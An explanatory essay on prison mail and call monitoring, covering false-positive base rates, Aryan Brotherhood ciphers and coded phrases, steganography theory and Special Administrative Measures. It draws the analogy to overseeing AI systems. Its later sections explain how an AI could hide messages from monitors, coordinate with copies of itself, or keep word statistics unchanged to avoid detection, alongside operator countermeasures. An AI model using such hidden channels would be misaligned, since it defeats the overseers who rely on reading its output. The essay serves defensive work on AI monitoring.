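Errors in transcription could also affect some inmates more than others. LEO Technologies has defended Verus as "non-biased" because it analyses only the words in a transcript and not the caller's identity. That defence depends on the transcripts being equally accurate for everyone. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five commercial systems, including Amazon's, on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since, and the study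 did not use prison calls, so the gap on prison calls today could be quite different. If a gap remains, the software could miss more threats from the speakers it transcribes less accurately and flag more of their harmless remarks.

### Lawyers' calls and other uses

Telephone systems usually record every call except those to listed lawyers, so leaving one lawyer's number off the list can expose a privileged conversation. People in several states have sued Securus for recording such calls. The company has settled some of the lawsuits and denies recording protected calls on purpose. That may well be true, but an accidental recording harms the client just as much if a prosecutor hears it.

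Automatic transcription makes these mistakes more serious. If staff listen to only a small share of calls, they probably won't hear a lawyer's call recorded by accident. Once software has transcribed every call, anyone with access can find it with a search. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski found that agencies had used Verus to scan for conversations that included the Spanish word for lawyer. Such a search would find privileged calls, but its use doesn't prove that anyone read them, because inmates also mention lawyers to their relatives.

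Critics also object to what officials look for. Officials in Calhoun County, Alabama, searched for calls in which inmates said the jail was clean, hoping to use them to help fight lawsuits. A LEO executive then cited this in a sales pitch to another jail. In Suffolk County, Verus flagged a call in which an inmate told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak and discussed contacting the media. Nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees received a report on the call. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said that protecting jail officials' reputation was not a legitimate reason for surveillance.

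Dozens of rights groups demanded a crackdown on Verus in February 2022, according to The Star's *Crack down on US prison surveillance tech, rights groups urge* (2022). They pointed out that many people in jail are still awaiting trial and preparing their defence. Makar questions whether prisoners and their relatives can meaningfully consent to monitoring when they have no other way to stay in touch.

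Suffolk's undersheriff, Kevin Catalina, replied that the county tells all inmates about the monitoring and that the system had prevented suicides and solved violent crimes. LEO also said that inmates are notified, and added that the person on the other end hears the same announcement. It said Verus was not a biometric tool, but in July 2026 it launched Verus Voice AI, which identifies callers by their voices. The company promises that qualified staff will review every finding before anyone acts on it. But Stan (2026) noted in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that the tool's product page also offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified".

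### Ten thousand flags

Human review is a safeguard only if reviewers can keep up with the messages that software flags. Suppose inmates send a million messages, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 90 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one in 112 flagged messages will be harmful.

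These numbers are invented, but a base rate of 100 harmful calls per million is not absurd. Suffolk County's 96 reports amount to 38 per million calls, although a report is not the same as a harmful call.

The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

share = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c is the share of harmful messages that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. When harmful messages are rare, f matters much more than c. A perfect catch rate would raise the number of real flags only from 90 to 100. For half the flags to be real at the original catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 11,000.

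The base rate of harmful messages matters just as much. If the same detector screened a group in which 1 percent of messages were harmful, nearly half of its flags would be correct. This is another reason to concentrate monitoring on high-risk inmates.

Even the poor detector saves a great deal of reading. At half a minute per message, reading all one million would take over 8,300 hours, and reading only the flagged ones would take 84. The harder problem is keeping reviewers alert when more than 99 percent of the messages they read are harmless.

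A second screening stage can help. Suppose another reviewer, a person or a program, examines only the flagged messages and has the same error rates as the first detector. It will keep 81 of the 90 harmful messages and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so 45 percent of the messages still flagged will be harmful.

That is probably too optimistic, because the two stages' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The harmless messages that reach the second stage, such as a joke about killing someone, have already looked suspicious once. If the second reviewer wrongly keeps 20 percent of them, fewer than 4 percent of the final flags will be real.

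| Stage | Harmful messages among the flags | Harmless messages among the flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second stage, wrongly keeps 20% of harmless flags | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

The second stage also increases the number of harmful messages the system misses from 10 to 19. To limit this, the second reviewer should have information that the first lacked, such as the inmate's earlier calls or visiting records. A similar program run on the same transcript will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

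### When reading is cheap and acting is not

An AI company can check far more communication than a prison can. One model can check everything another model writes, and a stronger model can review every flag. The hard part is deciding what to do about the flags that remain after that review.

Suppose the million messages are one day's answers from an AI system. If the operator blocked every answer the first detector flagged, it would withhold 9,999 harmless answers a day. If it stopped the whole system to investigate each flag, it would do so about once every 100 answers. Even with the second stage, under the optimistic assumption, it would stop the system about once every 5,500 answers, or 181 times a day. No company would run a product that way for long, and its staff would probably start to ignore the flags or raise the threshold until flags became rare.

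A better approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. The operator could withhold and replace every answer that the first detector flags, which takes little effort, and investigate only the flags that the second stage confirms. It would then withhold all 90 of the harmful answers that the first detector caught, including the nine that the second stage would have cleared. But a system that is trying to get something harmful through gets another attempt with each replacement, so the operator should limit the retries and keep a record of them.

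None of this helps with the 10 of the 100 harmful answers that the first detector never flags. Missing one harmful answer in ten may be tolerable if a harmful plan needs dozens of them, but not if one is enough to cause a disaster.

The base rate may also be less stable for an AI system than for a prison. A prison's messages come from many people with different aims, so the rate probably changes slowly. A single model may answer all of a company's customers, and if a common kind of request triggers harmful behaviour, the rate could jump in a day. The jump might be visible in the number of flags even when no single flag is convincing. If harmful answers rose from 100 to 1,000 a day, the first detector would produce about 810 extra flags. Chance alone would typically move the daily number of flags by only about 100, so the increase would stand out, unless customers had also changed what they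 asked for.

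## The Aryan Brotherhood's letters and the theory of hidden messages

A monitor can flag a message only if something in it looks suspicious. In August 1997, leaders of the Aryan Brotherhood, a white supremacist prison gang, used invisible ink to send an order for war from the federal Supermax prison in Florence, Colorado, to the penitentiary at Lewisburg, Pennsylvania. Two inmates died in the violence that followed.

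A jury convicted the leaders in 2006 after a five-month trial. In *United States v. Bingham*, Rymer (2011) upheld two of the convictions for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and described in detail how the order travelled. Her account favours the prosecution because an appeals court must read the evidence that way when deciding whether it was sufficient.

### How the order reached Lewisburg

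A three-man commission ran the Aryan Brotherhood in the federal prisons, and any two of its members could authorize a war. Barry Mills and Tyler Bingham were at Florence, and the third commissioner, Al Benton, was at Lewisburg.

The enemy was a rival gang, the DC Blacks. Its members killed a white inmate at Lewisburg in December 1996, and on 2 January 1997 about a dozen of them attacked six white inmates at Marion. Officials then moved Michael Wagner, a Brotherhood member, from Marion to Florence so that he could not retaliate, but the move let him communicate with Mills. Although Wagner was in "the hole", where inmates spend 23 hours a day in their cells, he told Mills through connecting drainage pipes that there was a war at Marion. The gang had already used an inmate transferred from Lewisburg to Marion to carry a message to "get ready".

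Mills told Wagner to wait. Mills would write that a baby was a boy if the commission approved a war, or a girl if it called the war off. That summer he wrote that he did not know which it would be, but was "hoping for a girl, while preparing for either".

He made up his mind in August, after learning that the DC Blacks planned to kill two Brotherhood members at Marion, and three messages followed.

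| Date | From and to | Who handled it | How it was hidden | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived 14 August | Mills to Bingham, both at Florence | Chris Risk, a gang member, passed it on | Slang for the rival gang, otherwise plain words | The war is on; tell Lewisburg |
| Sent 14 August, arrived 27 August | Bingham to Benton at Lewisburg | Ronald Slocum delivered it | Invisible ink | "War with DC Blacks", signed T.D. |
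| Written 17 August | Bingham to Mills | Jonathan McGinley wrote it out for Bingham | An agreed phrase and a two-symbol cipher | Please confirm the order |

Bingham sent the order to Lewisburg after Risk assured him that the first message came from Mills. McGinley wanted more certainty and pressed Bingham to check with Mills directly. The letter McGinley wrote for Bingham announced that Bingham's son's wife had given birth to "a strapping eight pound seven ounce baby boy". The boy meant war, and the numbers, with "a" read as one, gave 187, the section of the California Penal Code on murder. McGinley also mixed printed and cursive characters in a pattern that spelled out a second message, "Confirm message from Chris to move on DC."

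After the order arrived, Benton telephoned Slocum to verify the reason for it. The call suggests that Slocum was outside prison. Slocum couldn't help, and Benton went ahead anyway, later explaining that two commissioners had voted and he had no say. On 28 August he and other members killed Frank Joyner and Abdul Salaam. The Los Angeles Times' *Four in Aryan Brotherhood Guilty* reports that six inmates were stabbed that day, including the two who died.

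Bingham had also ordered two killings at Florence, but they never happened because the staff there put every Brotherhood member in solitary confinement after the Lewisburg killings. The staff acted on news of those killings and did not need to find or decode a message.

Other accounts of the case differ. *Criminal Codes and Ciphers* (Olson, 2008), a conference abstract by an FBI codebreaker, describes the murder order itself as the enciphered message. *When Killers Leave Ciphers* (Bauer, 2017) adds that one gang member confused the dates and struck early, which exposed a plan for attacks on a single day. Rymer's opinion supports neither version. She places the cipher in the letter to Mills and attributes the lack of further murders to the lockdown. Her account is probably more reliable because it rests on the trial record.

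### How investigators read the letters

Invisible ink was the easiest of the three methods to read. Benton testified that the writing appeared when someone held the paper over a flame. NPR's *Trial of Aryan Brotherhood Leaders Wraps Up* reported that jurors saw the message and that prosecutors said the ink was urine. A prison officer could have read it the same way, but would have needed a reason to try, and heating every letter would have been slow.

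The letter to Mills used a cipher that Francis Bacon, the English philosopher, had devised about 400 years earlier to write any letter of the alphabet with only two symbols. Codebreakers at the FBI Laboratory handle such messages, and Olson lists the 1997 case among those in which their work played a major part. Nobody seems to have deciphered the letter before the killings. If someone had done so on the day McGinley wrote it, the Bureau of Prisons would have had ten days' warning before the order reached Benton.

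The meaning of the agreed phrase was harder to prove. Nothing in the text shows that "baby boy" means war, so prosecutors needed witnesses who knew what it meant, and most of the government's informants had received money or shorter sentences. Benton himself got nine years for a crime that could have brought the death penalty. A defence lawyer, Mark Fleming, also complained that many informants had lived in the same unit at Florence, where they had time to coordinate their stories. Bingham argued on appeal that his message to Benton was only a warning, and that the visible text of the letter to Mills meant nothing.

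Anyone can check the cipher without trusting an informant, and an accidental mixture of handwriting would almost never spell out 33 letters of sensible English. Its content, a request to confirm an order "to move on DC", makes the informants' reading of "baby boy" much more believable. The prosecution would have had a weaker case if Bingham had relied on the phrase alone.

A later trial shows what can happen without such a check. Sandlin's *Aryan Brotherhood members plotted to kill deputy* covers a 2008 case in New Mexico about a letter from Richard Aue, a Texas inmate. The report calls Aue a general of the Aryan Brotherhood, although his group may have been separate from Mills's. A paid informant, Donald Wilson, testified that the letter contained a coded order to kill a sheriff's deputy. The letter complained about a dead member and said that anyone who doubted Aue was serious was "smoking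 crack". Wilson said the complaints were meant to mislead the officers who would read it. He may have been right, but anyone who can dismiss contrary evidence as a disguise can read a murder order into almost any angry letter.

When the 2006 jury had to choose between death and life imprisonment for Mills and Bingham, the lawyers disagreed about whether prisons could now stop such messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prison Gang Leaders Get Life Terms*, the defence said the Bureau of Prisons had improved its security enough to intercept them. The prosecutor replied that the two men knew how to get around secure prisons and had hidden notes in the text of library books. The jury deadlocked, so both men received life sentences. The unread emails from 2015 to 2017 that auditors later found suggest that the defence was too optimistic about the prison system as a whole, though perhaps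 not about these two men.

### The codes inmates use

FBI codebreakers sort inmates' messages by how they hide their meaning. *Cracking the bad guys' codes* (Fleischmann, 2014) reports a talk by one of them, Deneen Hernandez, who had worked on codes since 1990. A cipher replaces or rearranges individual characters. A concealment hides the message in innocent text or a picture, for example in the first letter of every word or the symbols around a drawing's border. A code replaces whole words or phrases, so "bananas" might mean heroin.

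Ciphers often look strange, which draws attention, and experts can break simple ones quickly. Hernandez's unit took two hours to decipher a letter in which Joseph Smith, who had murdered an 11-year-old girl in Florida, told his brother where he had disposed of evidence. Codebreakers count how often each symbol occurs and look for common words such as "the" and "and". Some writers try to defeat the counting by using several symbols for the same letter. In Nautilus' *The Prison Guard With a Gift for Cracking Gang Codes*, Gary Klivans, a former jail officer in New York State, described a gang code with 40 symbols for 26 letters, including three for "E".

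Klivans broke his first code by considering what the writer was likely to say. The letter mentioned a "third crown" in English and later had a 3 followed by five unknown symbols, which he guessed spelled "crown". A repeated group of three symbols looked like the initials of a Latin Kings gang motto. These two guesses gave him enough letters to work out the rest. He also said that codes vary from place to place and that a gang replaces a code once the police have cracked it. Breaking one code therefore may not help for long.

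Concealed messages are more likely to get past a busy reader because the page looks normal. *FBI Still Uses Old Fashioned Cryptanalysts to Break Codes* quotes an example published by the FBI, in which an inmate wrote to a friend about the perils of drugs and a coming visit from his children. Every fifth word belonged to a hidden message approving the murder of a fellow gang member. Staff do catch some of these messages. According to Business Insider, staff at the Fulton County Jail in Atlanta intercepted an innocuous-looking letter that contained an encoded order to attack one of their colleagues.

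Codes built on agreed meanings can leave no trace. Kevin Roach, a senior Brotherhood member who defected in 1998, testified about a letter he had written that year to a released member. The Los Angeles Times' *Prison Bars Didn’t Stop Gang’s Reach* reports that the letter urged the man to give up construction and follow his dream of running a restaurant. Roach said it was an order to start cooking methamphetamine for sale or be killed. Rayful Edmond used the same technique when he talked about his tall girlfriend.

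Inmates can also send signals without words. At Florence, gang members smuggled notes in peanut shells to inmates in solitary confinement, who answered by doing a set number of push-ups or sit-ups. The sender could watch them on the prison's closed-circuit television. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Intelligence Report Special Edition Aryan Prison Gangs* (2014) says that leaders also bribed guards and subpoenaed one another to court hearings, where they used hand signals.

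People outside can also signal to inmates without sending them anything. Near Naples, a clan of the Camorra, the local mafia, ran an illegal radio station that played songs with dedications. According to a Radio World summary of a report in the British *Times*, police said the dedications were messages to clan members listening in jail, and that some were a prearranged code for gangsters still at large. Reading inmates' mail could not have stopped these messages. The prison could have taken away the radios, but that would have punished every inmate who listened to music.

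### Simmons's two prisoners

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons turned this kind of situation into a mathematical problem in 1983. In his problem, two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but only if his own messengers carry them and he can read everything. He allows it partly because he hopes to forge a letter that one of them will believe. The prisoners must hide their plan from him and be able to tell a real letter from a forgery.

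Simmons's solution hides a message in the code that proves a letter is genuine. The prisoners agree beforehand on a secret way to calculate this short code, which they attach to each letter. The warden accepts this because he can still read the letter itself. If the method allows two valid codes for every letter, the sender can use one to mean "yes" and the other to mean "no". Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The drawback is that a forger is more likely to guess a valid code when there are more of them.

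Simmons later explained that the puzzle grew out of plans to verify a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side would have relied on authenticated messages from sensors on the other's territory, and he saw that the authentication could secretly carry information the treaty did not allow.

The Brotherhood worried about forgery too. Bingham asked Risk whether the first message was genuine, McGinley wanted confirmation from Mills, and Benton telephoned Slocum. None of these checks was strong, and the extra calls and letters gave investigators more to find. Officials who knew the convention might have sent a forged letter announcing a girl.

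Later researchers distinguished passive wardens, who only read messages and decide whether to let them through, from active wardens, who also alter messages to destroy anything hidden in them. These researchers call hiding messages steganography, and they call the innocent-looking text that carries a hidden message the cover text. Federal prisons have mostly acted as passive wardens, reading some letters, copying a few and sending them on unchanged.

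### When a hidden message is undetectable

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a precise definition of security against a passive warden. Imagine listing every letter an inmate might write, with the probability of each. Then make the same list for letters that contain hidden messages. If the two lists of probabilities are identical, the warden can't do better than guessing, however clever he is and however much computing power he has. Cachin measured the gap between the lists with a quantity called relative entropy:

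D = Σ C(x) × log2( C(x) / S(x) )

Here x runs over all possible letters, C(x) is the probability that an ordinary letter reads x, and S(x) is the probability that a letter with a hidden message reads x. The hiding method is perfectly secure if D is zero. As D grows, the warden has more evidence for telling the two kinds of letter apart.

Suppose an inmate normally signs nine letters in ten "Love" and one in ten "Yours". He then starts using the sign-off to send hidden answers, with "Love" for no and "Yours" for yes, each equally often. D is then about 0.53 for each letter. The warden can learn very little from one letter, since an innocent letter sometimes ends with "Yours" too, but the evidence accumulates over many letters. If he becomes suspicious whenever four or more letters out of ten end with "Yours", he will catch this inmate 83 percent of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent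 one only 1.3 percent of the time, though in a large prison that would still be many innocent inmates.

To be safe, the inmate has to use "Yours" only as often as he did before. He can still send messages this way, but he has to spread them over more letters and use a method that makes the pattern of sign-offs look random to anyone without the key.

McGinley's letter fell well short of Cachin's standard. Few people switch between print and cursive within a passage, so the handwriting alone could have made a careful reader suspicious. The announcement of the baby came much closer, because inmates do write about grandchildren. Bingham had three sons, so the news was plausible.

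Mills's letter from that summer, in which he wrote about waiting for a baby, was riskier. He had been in prison continuously since the 1970s and had only one known relative, so an officer who knew his file might have wondered whose baby it was. An officer should compare a letter with what that inmate would ordinarily write, but one who reads hundreds of strangers' letters a week can't do that.

### How much fits in a letter

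The capacity of a hidden channel depends on how many choices the writer can make without arousing suspicion. Information theorists measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Choosing among k equally acceptable phrasings carries log2 k bits, so a choice between two carries one bit, a choice among four carries two, and a choice among eight carries three.

In Bacon's cipher, each letter of the cover text takes one of two forms, so it carries one bit. Four letters give only 16 combinations, too few for an alphabet, but five give 32. The cipher therefore needs five cover letters for every hidden letter.

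In Bacon's own table, D is AAABB and C is AAABA. To hide "DC" in the words "my boys wife", a writer could let print stand for A and cursive for B:

| | First five letters | Next five letters |
|---|---|---|
| Cover text | m y b o y | s w i f e |
| Handwriting | print, print, print, cursive, cursive | print, print, print, cursive, print |
| Pattern | A A A B B | A A A B A |
| Hidden letter | D | C |

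This example is an illustration, and the gang may have assigned the two styles differently. Bingham's hidden request to Mills has 33 letters, so it needed at least 165 letters of cover text. The sentence announcing the birth has 79 letters, so a little more than two sentences of that length would have been enough.

Choices of wording can carry a similar amount without odd handwriting. If a letter has 20 places where the writer could use any of four equally natural phrases, the choices carry 40 bits, enough to spell out eight characters at Bacon's rate of five bits each. If some phrases are more natural than others, the writer can safely hide less. The inmate who normally writes "Love" nine times in ten can hide at most about 0.47 bits in each letter's sign-off without changing his usual frequencies, compared with one bit if he normally used both sign-offs equally often.

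Numbers are convenient for the same reason. There are 64 possible birth weights from six pounds to nine pounds fifteen ounces, counting in whole ounces. If all were equally likely, a weight would carry six bits, more than enough for one letter of the alphabet. Some weights are more common than others, so the true figure is lower, but stating a weight takes only a few words.

An order to attack or wait needs only one bit. Mills could announce a war by changing "girl" to "boy" because he had already arranged what each word would mean. The hidden order "War with DC Blacks" would have taken 75 bits in Bacon's cipher. When conspirators plan ahead, their agreement contains most of the information, and the later message only has to select an option.

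Shorter letters would leave less room to hide a map or a list of names, but only an extreme limit would stop inmates from sending even one bit of hidden information. An inmate allowed one birthday card a year could still send one bit by choosing between two cards.

### What an active warden can destroy

An active warden doesn't have to find a hidden message to destroy it. If staff typed out every letter and delivered only the typed copy, invisible ink and mixed handwriting would never reach the recipient. Paraphrasing also changes the word order and the choice between synonyms. A random delay removes signals that depend on when a message arrives.

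| Where the message is hidden | Retyping | Paraphrasing | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible ink | Destroys it | Destroys it | No effect |
| Mixed print and cursive | Destroys it | Destroys it | No effect |
| Every fifth word | No effect | Usually destroys it | No effect |
| Choice between equivalent phrases | No effect | Usually destroys it | No effect |
| Time of sending | Little effect | Little effect | Destroys it if the delay is long enough |
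| An agreed meaning, such as "boy" | No effect | Usually no effect | No effect unless the order has a deadline |

Retyping and paraphrasing Bingham's letter to Mills would have removed most of its hidden content. Typing it would have removed the cipher. A paraphrase might have rounded the baby's weight to "about eight and a half pounds", which would have removed the reference to murder. But an accurate paraphrase would still have said that the baby was a boy. That convention relies on the letter's open meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve.

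Delaying messages would not have saved Joyner and Salaam unless the delay had been long enough for officials to learn of the plan. The ink message took 13 days to arrive and still worked, because Bingham hadn't set a date. Delay might have disrupted his plans at Florence, though. In his note to Roach there, he described "multiple/simultaneous action" and promised to send the starting time later. A plan like that can fail if one group gets the starting time a day after another.

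Checking facts is a better defence against an agreed phrase. Bingham's code depended on his being able to announce a grandson whether or not he had one. If the officers had confirmed each family event before passing on the news, he would have had to wait for a real birth, and could not have chosen the sex. Such checks would be absurdly intrusive for ordinary inmates, although staff might manage them for a few. They also fail when the writer can choose among true statements, because his choice of which news to mention can carry the message.

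These measures make letters worse for people who aren't hiding anything. A typed copy loses a child's drawing, and few people would want an officer's paraphrase of a letter from their husband. An AI operator can apply the measures more freely, because the AI's answers are already typed, with no ink or handwriting to remove, and a second model could paraphrase each one within seconds. Customers may not mind getting a paraphrase of ordinary advice, but they will mind if the answer is a contract or a computer program, where changing a few words can change what it does. The operator also has to trust the paraphrasing model, which could preserve a hidden message or add one of its own.

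Restricting an AI's answers removes more of the room for hidden messages. If it must answer each question by picking one of four options, it can send at most two bits per reply. If only one option is correct, it can send a hidden message only by sometimes answering wrongly, and an operator who can check the answers will eventually notice. But this works only for questions with checkable answers, and much of the value of a capable AI lies in answering questions nobody knows the answer to yet.

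### What an AI would need

An AI could not get much use from steganography alone. Like Bingham, it would need a recipient who knew the key or convention for decoding its messages, and most people who read an AI's answers don't know one. If the AI explained the convention in the same channel, the monitor could read the explanation too.

The more likely recipient is another piece of software. It might be a second copy of the model, or the same model later, if the operator saves its notes and feeds them back to it. Because two copies share the same training, they might both treat a certain choice of words as meaningful without having agreed to do so. A witness exposed the Brotherhood's convention in court by describing an earlier conversation, but the two copies would have had no such conversation. In research from 2025 and 2026, language models could sometimes pass hidden information in ordinary-looking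 text, though their success depended heavily on the conditions.

A program could also meet Cachin's standard more easily than a person could. A language model draws each word from a list of probabilities, whereas no inmate knows exactly how often he would write "Yours". A program with access to that list and a secret key could, in principle, choose words that carry a message while keeping the probabilities the same. It is much less clear that a model could do this just by writing, without other software to handle the key and the calculations.

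The operator also has the advantage of being able to ask a model the same question a thousand times to learn its usual range of answers. If the operator knows what to measure, this would reveal a model that hides messages only occasionally, but not one that hides them in every answer, because the hidden messages would then be part of the usual range. Comparing the model with a different one could help, although two models may write differently for innocent reasons.

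The operator can also test the suspected recipient. Suppose a copy of the model performs a task better after reading the first model's notes. The operator can paraphrase the notes, give them to a fresh copy and see whether the improvement disappears. If it does, the original wording may have carried information beyond its visible meaning, or the paraphrase may have lost a useful detail. The operator would therefore need to repeat the test with several careful paraphrases, and with notes from a model that nobody suspects.

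## Tight restrictions on a few dangerous inmates

Between 2002 and 2004, three inmates of the federal Supermax prison in Florence wrote about 90 letters to Islamic extremists outside. The three, Mohammed Salameh, Mahmud Abouhalima and Nidal Ayyad, were serving sentences for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Some letters went to members of a terrorist cell in Spain. Mohamed Achraf, whom Spain charged in 2004 with plotting to blow up the National Justice Building in Madrid, had a letter from Salameh. News reports in March 2005 said that another man arrested in Spain had used the letters to recruit suicide attackers.

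*The Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Mail for High-Risk Inmates* (2006), an investigation by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, does not report that any of the letters ordered an attack. But a letter that encourages recruits can also be dangerous, and a prison officer may find it harder to recognise than an order.

### Why nobody stopped the letters

Staff at Florence knew about some of the men's letters to extremists in Spanish prisons, but they did not understand what the contact might mean and never told the FBI. The FBI agent assigned to the prison did not watch its terrorist inmates closely until August 2004, when the Spanish authorities, who were investigating the recipients, told the FBI about the letters.

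Monitoring was even harder when inmates used Arabic. In 2003 an employee who translated Arabic warned his warden that Arabic letters and calls were going unmonitored, and proposed sending them all to three Arabic-speaking colleagues. He never got a reply. Another employee, who had no training in intelligence work, had translated for Florence's Arabic-speaking terrorists since 2001, at first on top of a different job.

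The three bombers were also not under Special Administrative Measures (SAMs), the strictest limits the federal government can place on an inmate's communications. No policy required anyone to consider SAMs for a convicted terrorist. The Bureau's director told the inspectors that the Bureau had previously encouraged even these inmates to keep in touch with family and friends, with few limits.

The inspectors made 15 recommendations. They wanted staff to read all mail to and from inmates on the monitoring lists, with proper translation and better counterterrorism training for those reading it. They also asked the Justice Department to consider SAMs for every inmate linked to terrorism, both on arrival and after conviction. The department had already placed the three bombers under SAMs.

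### How SAMs work

The Bureau introduced these measures against violence and terrorism in *Scope of Rules* (1996). A related set of rules covers inmates who might reveal classified information. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, in *Requests For Special Confinement Conditions*, describes how an order comes about:

1. A federal prosecutor's office, another law enforcement agency or an intelligence agency writes to the Attorney General. It must describe the inmate's history of violence or of inciting it, and justify each restriction it wants.
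2. The Office of Enforcement Operations, part of the department's Criminal Division, asks the Bureau how it is holding the inmate. If prosecutors made the request, the office also asks the FBI or another agency involved whether it agrees. It then drafts a recommendation.
3. The Attorney General decides whether there is a "substantial risk" that the inmate's communications could lead to death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can impose the measures.
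4. The Bureau tells the inmate about the restrictions and the reasons for them, although it may leave out some reasons for security.

At first an order lasted 120 days. *National Security; Prevention of Acts of Violence and Terrorism* (2001) extended this to as much as a year, and officials can renew an order indefinitely. They no longer have to show that the original circumstances still exist, only that the measures are still reasonably necessary. The Bureau argued that some conspiracies take far longer than 120 days, and that an inmate might be inactive in one for a while and then return to it.

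The agency that sponsors the order does the monitoring. For most terrorists, this is the FBI. The table combines the call and letter limits at Florence in 2018, from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, with the other standard conditions in 2006. It leaves out contact with lawyers.

| Channel | What the inmate may do | What the FBI does |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Make two to four 15-minute calls a month to approved contacts, booked 14 days ahead | Listens live and studies the recording afterwards |
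| Outgoing letters | Send up to six pages a week to an approved contact | Reads each letter before release, within 14 working days, or 60 if it needs translation or may contain a code |
| Incoming letters | Receive any number from approved contacts | Reads them before delivery, with the same deadlines |
| Visits | See one adult relative at a time, without physical contact | Listens live |
| Newspapers and magazines | Read approved ones after at least 30 days, without sharing them | Decides which parts to remove |
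| Television and radio | Use channels that do not mainly broadcast news | No routine role |

The contacts are normally close relatives, and the FBI checks that they are related to the inmate. Calls and visits must be in English unless an approved translator can follow them live. The authorities may also put microphones outside the cell to record what the inmate says to others.

Restricting the news makes it harder for people outside to signal to an inmate, as the Camorra did with its radio dedications. A coded notice in a newspaper could still get through, but it would be a month old.

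### Twenty-seven inmates

SAMs apply to very few people. The Bureau held 34 inmates under them in May 2006. On 1 May 2018 it held 27 terrorist inmates under FBI-sponsored SAMs, about 5 percent of the 512 inmates whom auditors had linked to terrorism. Three more were in prisons or jails outside the Bureau's system.

With so few inmates and such low limits, complete monitoring is feasible. If all 27 inmates made four full calls a month, the FBI would have to listen to 27 hours of calls a month. Listening to every call in the federal system in the late 1990s could have taken about 30,000 hours a day.

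In 2018, however, the auditors found that the FBI could not connect directly from its office to a live call at Florence. Prison staff either played the call through computer speakers next to a speakerphone or taped two telephone handsets together so that the FBI could listen through the second one. A Bureau official said this had gone on for more than eight years. FBI staff complained that they often struggled to hear, so they could miss the moment to cut off a call. They later received a better recording, and its translation could differ significantly from the live one.

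At the Metropolitan Correctional Center in New York, the auditors sat in on a call that an FBI translator was monitoring from Jacksonville, Florida, and he told them he could not hear much of anything. No FBI agent was listening, although the auditors had heard that one normally would be. An FBI official said that having a translator on the line satisfied the requirement for live monitoring. This one call shows that the FBI could count a call as monitored when the only person monitoring it could barely hear it, but it doesn't show how often monitoring failed.

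In 2017, terrorist inmates under SAMs received 179 books, including 21 that the Bureau handed over without giving the FBI a chance to review them. The FBI later found that at least one of the 21 promoted terrorism. The two agencies then agreed that the Bureau would send the FBI a list of all arriving books. The FBI also wanted an inventory of the books already in these inmates' cells, but the Bureau had not made one by February 2018.

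The auditors found no problems with how Florence handled these inmates' letters. In late 2017 the FBI began moving staff to a Bureau office in West Virginia where they could listen to calls directly. The auditors tested the connection and found the sound adequate, though translators working elsewhere would still depend on the old arrangements.

Monitoring was weaker for letters in 2006. Staff in at least three prisons reported waiting 6 to 18 months for the FBI to translate Arabic letters to or from inmates under SAMs, despite the 60-day limit. When one prison investigator asked about a delay, an FBI agent told him to give the inmate the mail untranslated.

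### Communications Management Units

Most terrorist inmates are not under SAMs. In 2006 the Bureau was drafting limits almost as strict for some of them: letters totaling three double-sided sheets a week to a single recipient, one 15-minute call a month and one hour of visits a month. It also began planning to gather its international terrorists in about six prisons, where it could concentrate its translators and analysts.

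The Bureau now holds some inmates in two Communications Management Units, where its own staff monitor their contact with the outside world more closely than in an ordinary prison. Under the federal regulation *Designation criteria* (eCFR), an inmate can qualify if his offence involved communication or association related to terrorism. The Bureau can place someone in these units without an order from the Attorney General.

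The auditors found that both units also lacked good enough equipment to monitor certain conversations between terrorist inmates, and staff at both complained about the sound quality. The units held only a small part of the group they seemed designed for. In May 2017 they housed 27 terrorist inmates, coincidentally the same number as were under SAMs a year later.

### The lawyer who carried a message

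The best-known breach of SAMs involved Lynne Stewart, a lawyer for Omar Abdel-Rahman. He was an Egyptian cleric serving a life sentence for his part in a plot to bomb landmarks in New York. His SAMs allowed him to communicate with almost nobody except his wife and his lawyers. Stewart had signed a promise not to use their meetings to pass messages between him and others.

In May 2000 Stewart visited Abdel-Rahman in a federal prison hospital in Minnesota with an interpreter, who read him messages from his followers. While the two men talked in Arabic, she made remarks in English so that the guards would think she was discussing the case with her client. The following month she told a Reuters reporter in Cairo that Abdel-Rahman no longer supported a ceasefire by the Islamic Group, an Egyptian militant organisation that regarded him as its spiritual leader.

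The FBI had secretly recorded the prison visit under a surveillance warrant, but the statement still reached the press. Stewart said she had been serving her client by keeping him in the public eye. A jury convicted her in 2005, and she eventually received a ten-year sentence. The trial judge found no evidence that the statement had caused anyone harm.

The other restrictions in Abdel-Rahman's SAMs, including the limits on his letters and calls, could not stop the message from getting out through Stewart, because prison staff normally could not monitor her conversations with him. She was also an approved contact with a professional licence to lose. Officials could check who she was, but that did not tell them what she would do with a message she sympathised with.

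Inmates can also misuse the privileged channel when their lawyers are honest. An inmate might ask his lawyer to pass on an innocent-sounding phrase whose meaning the lawyer doesn't know. Even the evidence that prosecutors must give the defence can spread extremist material. Ahmad Khan Rahimi, who set off bombs in New York and New Jersey in 2016, received extremist videos on hard drives as part of the case against him. In a room where inmates reviewed their evidence side by side, someone connected his drive to another inmate's computer. The Bureau later put Rahimi under SAMs, but could not work out how many inmates had received the material.

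### Luis Felipe's letters

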